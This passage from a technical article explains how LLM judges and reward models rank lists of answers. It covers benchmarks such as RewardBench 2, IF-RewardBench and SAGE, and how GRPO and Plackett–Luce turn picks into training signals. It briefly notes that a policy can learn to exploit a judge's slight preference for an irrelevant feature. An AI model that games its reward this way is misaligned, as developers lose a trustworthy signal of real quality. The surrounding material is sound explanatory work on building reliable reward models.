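RM-Bench is a better-established test, and its labels don't come from the four models. Yu and colleagues gave the judge a single principle, to put factual accuracy above style and length. They reported that it scored 86.4% overall, compared with 75.0% for the untrained Qwen3-8B. On the hard part, which they also used for their experiment with wording, the judge scored 84.4% and the untrained model 74.4%.

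*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA, corrects RewardAnything's overall score on RM-Bench to 83.1%. Yu and colleagues had averaged over all the test cases, whereas the benchmark averages the results of its four domains. RM-R1, a 32-billion-parameter judge that also reasons before giving a verdict, scores 83.9% by the benchmark's formula. RewardAnything therefore wasn't the best model on RM-Bench in mid-2025, contrary to its paper's claim, but it came close at a quarter of the size.

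The NVIDIA researchers also ran RewardAnything on two tests that Yu and colleagues hadn't used. On JudgeBench, which has difficult questions with objectively correct answers, it scored 62.6% when it had to choose the right answer in both orderings of each pair. Part of that low score comes from position bias. On PrincipleBench, which the NVIDIA researchers built from human labels, it scored 73.5%. Each of the 487 cases pairs an answer that meets a principle, such as including the essential information, with one that doesn't, and three annotators had to agree on both labels.

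PrincipleBench provides human evidence that RABench lacks, but it is weak evidence of how well a judge applies unusual principles. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, which can't read a principle, scored 89.5% on it. Most of the principles are things nearly everyone wants, such as accuracy, relevance and no repetition, so a judge with good general taste needs no instructions. The test does show that RewardAnything misses faults that a larger model, NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter baseline, catches. A better test would use human labels for principles that people don't all share, such as the gentle teasing in the PlayStation example.

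### Principles taken from people's comments

Wang, Zeng and colleagues also trained their own judges, using labels derived from human feedback. They started with 40,821 samples in which annotators had written about a paragraph of feedback on each response. DeepSeek-V3 turned each comment into short principles, each labelled "yes" or "no". For example, "The code lacks inline comments" becomes a principle about inline comments with the label "no". The model had to cite the words that supported each label, and the researchers discarded labels whose citations didn't match the feedback. They then kept a principle only if all the other annotators of the same response had raised something very similar. This left about 100,000 of 1.2 million labelled principles, with 1,414 distinct principles among them. Three volunteers checked a sample, and their majority verdict agreed with the extracted label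 88.9% of the time.

The resulting judge takes one response and one principle and predicts "yes" or "no" for whether the response satisfies the principle. The reward is log P(yes) − log P(no), so it rises as the judge assigns "yes" a higher probability. The judge can't compare several responses at once, but a developer can score each one separately and sort them by score.

One of their experiments compared training on one principle with training on many. The researchers trained one version on helpfulness alone and another on the whole collection, then gave the second version only "accuracy of information" to judge by in every test. On RM-Bench the broadly trained version scored 81.9% and the narrow one 79.9%. On JudgeBench they were about equal, at 70.9% and 71.4%. With a principle suited to each type of question, the broad version's scores rose to 83.6% and 76.3%. So training on a thousand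 principles reduces a judge's accuracy little or not at all, even if its developer only ever uses one, and it allows the developer to change that principle later.

### A judge that writes its own principles

DeepSeek-GRM, the judge from *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (April 2025), writes new principles for each new question. Liu and colleagues trained it from Gemma-2-27B, a general model with 27 billion parameters. It scores every answer from 1 to 10, and when a single answer is needed, a program picks the one with the highest score.

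A preliminary experiment showed why the judge needed training. On a set of hard chat questions, the untrained Gemma-2-27B was right 59.1% of the time without principles and 64.0% with principles it wrote itself. GPT-4o also wrote principles, and the researchers kept only those that had led GPT-4o to the correct verdict. With these, Gemma reached 68.0%. GPT-4o scored 76.1%, 75.9% and 77.8% under the same three conditions, so its own unfiltered principles didn't help. This filtering requires knowing the correct verdict, so it can't be done for a new question. The judge is therefore trained to write good principles in the first place.

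The method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, has two stages. In the first, the researchers have models write principles, a critique and scores several times for each list of answers, using lists of various lengths. They discard every attempt that reaches the wrong verdict and all attempts on lists that the model always gets right, since those are too easy to teach it anything. For hard lists, they also have the model make one attempt with the best answer revealed in the prompt. Then they fine-tune the judge on the remaining attempts. When the answer is revealed, the model sometimes skips the analysis and jumps to the verdict, particularly on reasoning tasks.

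The second stage uses GRPO with a much cruder reward than RewardAnything's. A verdict earns +1 if the best answer has a strictly higher score than every other answer, and −1 otherwise. For the earlier answers with true scores of 5, 2 and 1, scores of 9, 3 and 8 earn +1, although the second and third answers are in the wrong order. Scores of 8, 8 and 2 earn −1 because of the tie at the top. The reward ignores the order of the other answers and the distances between scores. But it needs only a label for the best answer, so any preference dataset will work, while RewardAnything's reward needs a full ranking with scores. Training can also use a single answer with a known score, in which case the judge has to match that score exactly.

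Liu and colleagues report average accuracy over four tests: Reward Bench, RMB, and two parts of a benchmark called PPE. The finished judge scored 69.9%, and a version that didn't write principles scored 67.5%. The first training stage alone gave 68.8% and the second alone gave 68.7%, so either stage by itself came within 1.2 points of the finished judge.

### Voting with several verdicts

Because the judge writes different principles each time, a developer can run it repeatedly and combine the verdicts. Liu and colleagues shuffle the answers before each run and add up the scores. If S_ij is the score of answer i in run j, its total after k runs is

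S_i = S_i1 + S_i2 + … + S_ik

With 32 runs, totals can range from 32 to 320, so ties become rare. Adding scores can select a different answer than counting how many runs prefer each one. Suppose three runs give answer A scores of 7, 7 and 9, and answer B scores of 8, 8 and 5. Two of the three runs prefer B, but A wins by 23 to 21. A should win if the third run's scores reflect a serious fault in B, but not if they result from a poor principle generated in that run.

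To deal with poor principles, the researchers trained a second model, called the meta reward model, to predict whether a verdict is correct. The program keeps only the half of the verdicts that the meta reward model rates highest and adds up their scores.

| Verdicts per list | All scores added | Best half added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | – |
| 8 | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 32 | 71.0% | 72.8% |

The starting score of 67.9% comes from sampling, where the judge picks its words partly at random so that repeated runs differ. A single run scored 69.9% when the judge always took the most probable next word. Compared with that run, eight verdicts without the meta reward model gain 0.7 points, and 32 gain 1.1 points. The meta reward model helps more than the extra runs, since eight verdicts with it score higher than 32 without it. On Reward Bench, plain voting over 32 verdicts brought the judge level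 with a version built on a 671-billion-parameter model, so voting can also substitute for size.

The judge was clearly weak on questions with verifiable answers. It scored 59.8% on the correctness part of PPE, while a reward model that outputs only a number, trained by the same researchers from the same base model, scored 66.7%.

A developer could also put principles into DeepSeek-GRM's prompt, as with RewardAnything. But DeepSeek-GRM's training rewards it for agreeing with the preference labels, whatever standard they reflect.

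### Judges since 2025

The rewards for both judges depend on the verdict and, for RewardAnything, its format. Neither reward depends on whether the reasoning is sound, so a judge that picks the right answer for a bad reason gets the same reward as one that picks it for a good reason. Two judges from 2026 were designed to address this.

*UniRRM*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a judge trained on pairs of answers and lists of four, in 103 languages. The judge analyses the request, writes its own criteria with a scale from 1 to 5, scores each answer and names the best. According to its model card (SUSTech-NLP's *UniRRM 8B*), the smaller version started from Qwen3-8B, as RewardAnything did. It was trained first on 35,749 examples written by a larger model, then with GRPO on 32,832 more.

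The card gives the weights of its reward as 0.8 for format, 0.15 for the correct verdict, and 0.05 for the quality of the criteria, which another large model rates. Format outweighs correctness, the reverse of RewardAnything's weighting, but GRPO compares verdicts only within a group. If all five verdicts in a group have the right format, the 0.8 is the same for each and cancels out. If one is unreadable, two are correct and two are wrong, the rewards are 0, 0.95, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.8, leaving out the small criteria score. The two wrong verdicts then get a positive advantage of about 0.28, so training reinforces them for being readable. The first stage of training presumably makes unreadable verdicts rare enough for this not to matter much.

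*UniRRM* claims results close to the best for models of its size, which implies that some model of that size did better. It also reports that its judge can handle forms of judging it wasn't trained on, presumably rating single answers, since the training data has only pairs and lists. Like DeepSeek-GRM, the judge writes its own criteria, so the results don't show how well it would follow criteria written by a developer.

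Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReflectRM*, trained a judge to assess reasoning directly. They had a model judge the same pair of answers several times, then paired an analysis that led to the right verdict with one that led to the wrong one. The judge learned to pick the better analysis, alongside its ordinary training on answers. At run time it writes eight verdicts and uses the one it is most confident in as a benchmark. It then takes a majority vote among only the verdicts whose analysis it rates better than the benchmark's. Average accuracy on four tests was 72.7% for the untrained Qwen3-4B, 73.5% after ordinary training on verdicts alone, and 76.4% with the full method. The judge compares only two answers at a time, but the idea does not require pairs.

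Its results also show that some 2025 scores have already been surpassed. On RMB, the 4-billion-parameter ReflectRM scored 77.1%, while DeepSeek-GRM with its meta reward model scored 70.3%, about the same as Qwen3-4B without further training (70.4%). DeepSeek-GRM still beat ReflectRM on RewardBench, by 90.4% to 86.7%, and on human preferences in PPE, by 67.2% to 64.2%. *mR3* (2025) trained judges to apply whatever rubric they receive, in many languages. Its 14-billion-parameter version averaged 85.04% on four pairwise benchmarks, about a point above its 120-billion-parameter teacher model.

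The later judges are harder to compare directly with RewardAnything on lists, because none has a reported score on RABench. General models, however, have improved a great deal since then. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the untrained Qwen3-4B picked the best of four shuffled answers from RewardBench2 in 55.8% of cases, and in only 26.7% on precise instructions, barely above chance. The newer Qwen3.5-4B, of the same size, reached 85.0% with reasoning in Subramanian's tests, though the comparison is rough because the samples and prompts differed. GPT-4.1, which RewardAnything nearly matched, dates from April 2025. Before training a judge, a developer should test a current general model with the intended principles on a few hundred labelled lists, because it may already do better than a judge trained by the 2025 recipes.

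## How often does the judge pick the right answer?

In Subramanian's 2026 tests, Claude Opus 5.5 picked the right answer out of four 88.7% of the time. Leading judges score much lower on other tests. The score depends on what counts as right, the number of answers and how similar they are.

### Three meanings of "right"

An answer can be right because people prefer it, because it is correct, or because it fits a stated principle. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the developer's principle calls for one-word answers. "Canberra" is correct and fits the principle. "Sydney" also fits it but is incorrect. A friendly paragraph about Canberra is correct, and users might prefer it, but it breaks the principle.

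A judge can do well by one standard and badly by another. RewardAnything, for example, did much better on RABench, where the labels follow stated principles, than on JudgeBench, where the labels mark the correct answer. Human preference also involves more than one standard. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) ranked the ten best reward models separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.57, so the models that were better at one tended to be worse at the other.

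### Why longer lists lower the score

A judge that guesses is right 50% of the time with two answers and 25% of the time with four. To compare scores across list lengths, one can calculate how much of the distance between guessing and perfection the judge has covered:

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

An accuracy of 70% covers 40% of that distance on pairs and 60% on lists of four.

Longer lists are also harder for a good judge, because the best answer has to beat every other answer. If it has a 90% chance of winning each comparison, and the comparisons are independent, it has a 72.9% chance of beating three other answers and a 47.8% chance of beating seven.

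The independence assumption usually fails because all the comparisons involve the same best answer. For example, a judge that underrates this answer for being short may rank all three rivals above it. A judge that scores four answers at random prefers the best one to each rival half the time. Under independence, it would pick the best answer 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time, but it actually does so 25% of the time. If a judge instead prefers the best answer to each rival 90% of the time, it picks that answer 70% to 90% of the time. The figure is 90% if its errors all fall in the same lists, and 70% if no two errors fall in the same list.

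### How the tests are built

RMB uses prompts from real conversations, which Zhou and colleagues sorted into 37 scenarios for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. Fourteen language models wrote the answers. GPT-4 listed five features that a good answer to each prompt should have and scored the answers on a five-point scale. Each best-of-n list has one winner and two to five lower-scoring answers. A judge passes a list if it prefers the winner to each of the others.

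In this test, generative judges compare the winner with each loser separately and never read the whole list, which also makes the test harder for them. A judge that flips a coin for each comparison passes 25% of lists with two losers and 3% of lists with five. A reward model that gives each answer a random score passes 33% and 17%. Zhou and colleagues found that generative judges lost more accuracy than score-producing models when tested on lists instead of pairs, perhaps partly because of this difference in chance pass rates.

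GPT-4's labels also limit what a high score can mean. People who compared 200 of the pairs agreed with the labels 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the labels on 83.8% of the helpfulness pairs, more often than people did. At that level, a further gain may only mean that a judge's choices are closer to GPT-4's.

RewardBench 2 relies less on taste. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, collected 1,865 prompts, most of them from real users and previously unpublished. Outside one special category, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the way the researchers identified the right answer depends on the category:

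| Category | Prompts | How the researchers chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree on which answers were accurate |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked a rule, such as not using the letter u |
| Maths | 183 | Majority vote among model answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | A model applied written rules on refusing, then a manual check |
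| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers respond to a slightly altered question |
| Ties | 102 | Written by hand, with several right answers |

The ties category has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. The reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one. It also gets credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose it gives red 8, green 7.5 and brown 3. The right answers differ by 0.5 and the wrong answer is 4.5 points below the lower of them, so the model meets both criteria. Scores of 9, 5 and 4 still put both right answers above the wrong one, but red is 4 points above green, while green is only 1 point above brown. A policy trained on such scores would learn to say "red" more than it learned to avoid "brown". A judge that only names one best answer gives no scores, so this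 category can't test it.

For the other categories, Malik and colleagues tested general models in two ways. In one, the model read all four answers and picked one. In the other, it rated each answer separately from 1 to 10, with partial credit for ties at the top. They report the better result for each model, which slightly favours general models over reward models that had only one attempt.

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can rank answers by how well they follow instructions. Its 842 instructions include long conversations and system prompts, and each has a checklist of about five requirements. Up to eight answers to each instruction come from the same model, as in GRPO training. For most instructions, two people marked whether each answer met each requirement, and a third person resolved disagreements.

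The researchers then drew a preference graph, in which an arrow connects two answers if one is clearly better, meaning that it meets every requirement the other meets and at least one more. Suppose a user wants a poem that rhymes, has eight lines and mentions the sea. Answer A rhymes and has eight lines, B only rhymes, and C only mentions the sea. A beats B, but neither can be compared with C, which mentions the sea but doesn't rhyme. Counting requirements would put A above C, although the user may care most about the sea. After two more people had checked every arrow, the average graph had 7.14 answers and 10.86 arrows, so about half of the possible pairs have no arrow.

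Wen and colleagues call this listwise evaluation because they score the judge's ranking of the whole group, although the judges either check one answer at a time against the list of requirements or compare the answers in pairs.

PrincipleBench, from the RLBFF paper, is the only one of these four tests that supplies a separate principle for every case. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA built its 487 pairs from unpublished annotations of seven kinds of fault, which they reworded as principles. The faults include missing information, repetition, awkward phrasing and replies in the wrong language. A judge that compares answers must choose correctly with the answers in either order, so it would pass 25% of the cases by guessing at random each time, while a judge that assigns random scores would pass 50%.

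RewardBench 2 is the only one of the four tests in which judges read a whole list, and it doesn't give them the developer's principles. None of the four can replace testing the judge on the developer's own labelled lists.

### The scores

These are the best results in the papers that introduced three of the tests. Each RMB figure is the average of the scores on the helpfulness and harmlessness lists. The IF-RewardBench figures are Kendall's τ, which averages 0 for random rankings.

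| Test | Date | Best prompted general model | Best trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMB, lists only | 2024 models | GPT-4o, 66% | Starling-RM-34B, 64% |
| RewardBench 2 | June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 79.5% | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B), 84.1% |
| IF-RewardBench, no checklist | March 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash, 0.513 | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B), 0.133 |

The same Skywork model leads the trained models on both of the newer tests, yet its τ of 0.133 means it ordered only about 57% of the pairs correctly. There were already signs of this in its RewardBench 2 results, where it averaged 84.1% but scored 98.4% on focus and 66.3% on precise instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower average but scored 89.8% on maths, 12 points above Skywork. The score in the category closest to a developer's task is therefore a better guide than the average.

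Judges did better on IF-RewardBench with a checklist. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 0.288 to 0.395, and the best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 0.609. People who hadn't helped build the test reached 0.755. The models' main weakness was that they missed violations. Answers met 74.6% of the requirements, so a judge that always says "met" is right about three quarters of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore measured how well judges identify violations, using F1, which combines the share of reported violations that are real with the share of real violations that the judge reports. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.681 and people scored 0.744, while small models such as Qwen3-8B scored below 0.3.

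Judges were better at checking numbers and formatting than at assessing style or whether an answer suited the situation. They also did worse when stronger models had written the answers, probably because those answers were better and more alike. A judge's accuracy can therefore fall during training as the policy improves, even though the judge hasn't changed.

More computation helped up to a point. When GLM-4.6 judged with a checklist, turning off its reasoning lowered its τ from 0.422 to 0.284. Taking a majority vote over five judgements raised it to 0.484, but nine judgements did no better than five.

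Newer models do better on RewardBench 2. Opus 5.5 scored 88.7%, compared with 79.5% for the best general model of mid-2025. Subramanian used only 300 prompts, so the margin of error is about 3.6 points and GPT-5.6, at 87.8%, is not measurably worse than Opus 5.5.

Scores from different papers can differ widely even for models of the same generation. Malik and colleagues measured 76.5% for Claude Opus 4, while Xie and colleagues measured 86.7% for the smaller Claude 4 Sonnet on nominally the same benchmark. This gap is as large as a year's progress, and differences in the prompt, the format or the choice of categories probably explain most of it. Only scores from the same test setup can show which of two judges is better.

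### Testing a judge without labels

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* argues against relying on human labels at all, because people disagree with each other and overlook errors in long answers. Its suite, SAGE, published in December 2025, measures whether a judge's verdicts are consistent. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question, and may call a pair equal.

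The first measure, intra-pair instability, is the share of pairs for which the verdict changes when the two answers swap places. The second, weak total order violation, is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. It also detects cycles among three or more answers.

SAGE has an easy set, in which six models of very different ability wrote the answers, and a hard set, in which a single model wrote all six. The table shows the share of pairs with unstable verdicts.

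| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The hard set is closer to the comparisons a judge makes in training or best-of-n. The human figures come from only 50 questions, and different people judged the two orders of each pair. These figures therefore include ordinary disagreement between two people and don't show that Gemini is more consistent than a single careful person.

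The two measures overlap heavily. Every unstable pair requires at least one changed verdict, so the 25% of pairs that are unstable for Gemini on the hard set account for at least 3.75 of its average 4.08 changes per question. Most of the inconsistency that SAGE finds is therefore sensitivity to the order of the answers, and little of it comes from cycles.

The researchers suspected that judges also change their criteria from one pair to the next, a form of principle drift, so they had a judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair. Instability fell by 16.1% and order violations by 11.0%. This supports giving the judge fixed principles, though most of the inconsistency remained. Combining the verdicts of three different models also made them slightly more consistent, while having copies of one model debate each other usually made them less consistent.

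Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would get a perfect score on both measures. But among 13 ordinary models, the less consistent judges also tended to make more errors on RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between instability and errors. SAGE is therefore a useful first check, especially as a full run of 19,500 judgements costs less than $7. It would stop being informative if developers trained judges to be consistent without also checking their accuracy. Developers can apply the same idea to a listwise judge by shuffling each list and counting how often the pick changes.

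### Does a better score lead to better results?

Developers want a judge that selects good answers or trains a good policy. Benchmark accuracy is a proxy that is easier to measure, but the first RewardBench was a poor one. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced the PPE benchmark, reports that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

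Later benchmarks predict best-of-n results much better. Zhou and colleagues had reward models choose among five answers, then compared the quality of the chosen answers with each model's rank on RMB. Their charts show positive rank correlations, generally stronger for RMB's lists than for its pairs. The first RewardBench correlated poorly with the same results. Zhou and colleagues left out generative judges because testing them would have required too much AI feedback.

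Malik and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 113 reward models. Each one chose among 16 answers to questions from seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills. The average quality of a model's choices had a correlation of 0.87 with its score on RewardBench 2. The reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The answers came from a fairly weak model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, because when the researchers tried stronger models, too many of the 16 answers were correct for the choice to matter much. The benchmark may therefore be less useful for choosing a judge when the policy is strong.

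Wen and colleagues had 15 judges choose among eight answers to each of 300 newly collected instructions, and had people check the chosen answers. They compared each benchmark's ranking of the judges with the ranking from this test using Somers' D, which compares how often two rankings put a pair of judges in the same order with how often they put them in opposite orders. In their chart, the result for IF-RewardBench was positive and clearly higher than for older benchmarks. But the new instructions tested the same skill as IF-RewardBench, and the researchers labelled the answers by the same procedure, so it had an advantage over benchmarks built in other ways.

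The link is much weaker when the reward model trains a policy. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimization. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Four of the 17 show the pattern:

| Reward model built from | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
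| Tulu 3 8B SFT, two datasets | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, one dataset | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 answers, yet it hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward model having started from a different model than the policy did. Reward models trained on prompts unlike those used to train the policy also did worse. The nine reward models with neither problem scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Excluding the three deliberately bad reward models, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.7 between a reward model's benchmark score and the score of the policy trained with it.

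RewardBench 2 can thus rule out very bad reward models for training, but it can't rank the decent ones. All 17 reward models output only a number. A prompted general model usually comes from a different family than the policy, and nobody has yet shown whether it suffers from the same mismatch when its picks, rather than its scores, supply the reward. Until someone tests this, a short training run with each of two or three promising judges is a better way to choose between them than a difference of a few points on a benchmark.

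## How do the picks train another model?

Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a prompt and the judge picks the third. A developer can use that pick to train the policy in four ways: fine-tune the policy on the winner, pair the winner with the losers as preference data, fit a separate reward model to many such picks, or use the pick directly as the reward in GRPO.

### Four routes from a pick to a policy

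Fine-tuning on the winner is the simplest route. The developer collects the winning answers to a few thousand prompts and trains the policy to reproduce them, as in the first step of RLHF. All the judging happens before training starts, and the training is ordinary next-token prediction. But the policy learns nothing from the losers. If all eight answers open with a needless apology, so does the winner, and fine-tuning reinforces the apology. In the other three routes, the apology cancels out because the losers share it. One round of fine-tuning also moves the policy only towards the best of its own eight answers, so further improvement requires generating new answers with the improved policy and repeating the process.

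Preference pairs make use of the losers. A pick from eight answers gives seven pairs, each with the winner on one side and a loser on the other. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, trains the policy on such pairs without a reward model. It takes the probability that the winner W beats a loser L to be

P = σ(β × [log(π(W) / π₀(W)) − log(π(L) / π₀(L))])

Here π is the probability that the policy assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy from before training assigns to it, and β is a constant. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with each answer's score replaced by β times the change in its log-probability. P starts at 50% because no probabilities have changed yet. With β = 0.1, doubling the winner's probability and halving the loser's raises P to about 53.5%, and further training keeps raising it. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*,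 used DPO with this β to build a Constitutional AI model for comparison with their own method.

Picking the best of eight answers produces seven pairs, which together count for too much in training. If all eight answers are equally good, each has a 1 in 8 chance of being the pick. The Bradley–Terry model treats the seven pairs as separate coin flips and gives that outcome a chance of 1 in 128. In a dataset with lists of different lengths, long lists then dominate training. Weighting each pair by one seventh, or keeping one random loser per pick, avoids this.

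Constitutional AI took the third route and fitted a separate reward model to picks between pairs of answers. The judge picks from a fixed set of lists once, and the fitted model then scores new answers with little compute. Fitting also evens out the judge's random errors, because thousands of picks determine the model's weights, but the model learns any error the judge makes consistently. Unless the reward model takes principles as input, as SALMON's did, changing a principle means collecting new picks and fitting again.

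Using the pick directly in GRPO means running the judge throughout training. It judges every group of answers the policy generates, so 1,000 steps with 32 prompts each take 32,000 judgements. But it always judges the policy's current answers, and the developer can change a principle before the next run without refitting anything.

### One winner and seven losers

In a group of eight where the picked answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The picked answer's advantage is (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about 2.65, and each other answer's is (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about −0.38. In a group of n answers, these advantages are √(n − 1) and −1/√(n − 1). They would be the same if the picked answer's reward were 100 instead of 1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

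With these numbers, a near-winner gets the same penalty as the worst answer in the group. The table below shows the same four answers under three kinds of verdict. The scores are invented, and the ranking column gives evenly spaced rewards to first through fourth place.

| Answer | Judge's score | Advantage from the pick | Advantage from the ranking | Advantage from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
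| A | 5 | 1.73 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| B | 4 | −0.58 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| C | 4 | −0.58 | −0.45 | 0.33 |
| D | 1 | −0.58 | −1.34 | −1.67 |

If training uses only the pick, it makes the good answers B and C less likely, at the same rate as the bad answer D. A full ranking helps B but still puts C below average, because a ranking without ties has to place one of two equally good answers above the other. If training uses the scores, it treats B and C alike and concentrates the penalty on D, provided the judge uses its scale sensibly.

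The harm to near-winners depends on how certain the judge is. If it would pick an answer from a group of eight with probability p, that answer's average advantage over many judgements is (8p − 1) / √7. An answer with a 30% chance of being picked has a positive average advantage, about 0.53, even though most individual judgements give it a negative one. The harm is greatest when the judge reliably picks the best answer, because the second-best then gets −0.38 every time. Averaging several picks over shuffled lists reflects the judge's uncertainty within a single group. If ten judgements give three answers five, four and one picks, their advantages are 1.95, 1.43 and −0.13, and the other five answers get −0.65 each. But if the judge always picks the same answer, the extra judgements don't change the advantages.

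The pick also can't show that a whole group is bad. If all eight answers recommend drugging the neighbour's dog, the least dangerous one still gets an advantage of 2.65. Pointwise scores only partly solve this problem, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Scores of 3, 2, 2 and 2 on a ten-point scale give the best answer an advantage of 1.73, exactly what a pick from four gives it. Pointwise scores do help when the answers are equally bad. If all four score 2, every advantage is zero, whereas a forced pick still trains the policy towards one of them, even if the choice was arbitrary. Over many lists arbitrary picks cancel out, but a slight preference for some irrelevant feature doesn't, and the policy can learn to exploit it.

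### The Plackett–Luce model

Fitting a reward model to picks requires a formula that connects a choice from a list to a score for each answer. The Plackett–Luce model provides one. If the answers in a list have scores r_1 to r_n, the probability that the judge picks answer i is

P(i) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_1) + … + exp(r_n))

For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

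The model treats a full ranking as a series of picks. The judge picks the best of three answers, then the better of the remaining two, and the probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of the two picks. If the answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.665 × 2.72 / (2.72 + 1), or 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. Under this model, the judge would therefore produce a different order more than half the time, even though the scores are clearly separated.

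Fitting adjusts the scores to make the observed picks as probable as possible. Each pick raises the winner's score in proportion to one minus its predicted probability, and lowers each loser's score in proportion to that loser's predicted probability. If the judge picks the first of the three answers, the scores change in proportion to 0.335, −0.245 and −0.090. If it picks the third, they change in proportion to −0.665, −0.245 and 0.910. A surprising pick changes the scores far more than an expected one. Plackett–Luce pushes down hardest on the losers with the highest predicted probabilities and hardly moves those with low ones, whereas GRPO pushes all the losers down equally.

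The formula assumes that the odds between any two answers don't depend on the other answers. In the example, the odds that the judge picks the first answer over the second are 0.665 to 0.245, or 2.72 to 1, and removing the third answer or adding ten more doesn't change them.

Near-copies break this assumption. Suppose a judge is equally likely to pick A or B, and the policy adds an answer almost identical to A. The formula gives all three answers the same score and a one-third chance each. A real judge would probably still pick B half the time and each version of A a quarter of the time, so B would be picked twice as often as either version. A model fitted to these picks would rate B 0.69 points above A, although the two are equally good. Groups written by one policy often contain several versions of the same answer, so a fitted reward model can underrate the policy's most common approach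 because the picks are split among its versions.

The assumption also conflicts with one reason for using lists. In the shop example, reading about the exchange makes "No, it's too late for a refund" look worse than it did alone. If a third answer exposes a fault in one of two others, the odds between those two change. Fixed scores can't reproduce that change exactly, because they are fitted as an average over the lists in which each kind of answer appeared. Developers can test how much this matters by having the judge choose between the same two answers with and without a third.

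### From picks under Claude's constitution to 89 weights

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) combined two of the four routes. They fitted a reward model to a judge's picks, then fine-tuned a policy on the answers that the reward model scored highest. Their reward model is distinctive because a person can read and change each of its weights.

The researchers ran the whole procedure separately with Google's Gemma 3 12B, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Each model was both the policy and its own judge. As a judge, it read the full text of Claude's constitution, a prompt and a numbered list of answers. It explained in two or three sentences which answer was best according to the constitution's principles, then wrote "Best:" and a number. The researchers removed that answer and asked again about the rest until they had a complete ranking.

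A model tends to write much the same answer each time it gets the same prompt, so the researchers added instructions to vary the answers. Each political question had nine answers, with arguments of different strengths for the left and the right. Each text that a user wanted feedback on had five, one for each rating from 1 to 5. Each harmful request had four: two from an existing dataset, a softened version of the more harmful one, and a refusal. The judge saw only the original prompt, not the added instructions. Each judge ranked about 800 lists, which takes roughly 3,200 picks given the size of the lists.

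The researchers also needed a description of each answer that a person could understand. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn the constitution into a rubric of 329 items, each with a definition, a scale and a passage from the source. One item measures how far an answer wavers when a user argues for crossing one of the constitution's absolute limits, from 0 for no wavering to 2 for treating the argument as potentially decisive. Many items rarely distinguished one answer from another in these experiments, so the researchers kept 89.

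Three of the 89 items can't be graded from the answer alone. For example, praise for a poem may be sincere or flattery. To tell which, the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a fresh answer from the same model and checks whether the assessment has changed. One item records changes towards what the user wants to hear, and another records changes away from it. The third tests for discrimination in the same way, except that the grader removes details such as names and pronouns.

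An answer's reward is the weighted sum of its 89 rubric scores:

r = β_1 s_1 + β_2 s_2 + … + β_89 s_89

The researchers chose the weights β that made the judge's rankings most probable under the Plackett–Luce model. If an item's weight is 0.69, an answer that scores one point higher than another on that item, and the same on everything else, is twice as likely to be picked.

Changing a weight can change which answer scores highest. Suppose three answers to a risky request are scored on helpfulness and harm, and the weight on harm stays at −1. A refusal scores 0 for helpfulness and 0 for harm, a cautious answer scores 2 and 1, and a full answer scores 3 and 3.

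| Weight on helpfulness | Refusal | Cautious answer | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 4 | 4.5 |

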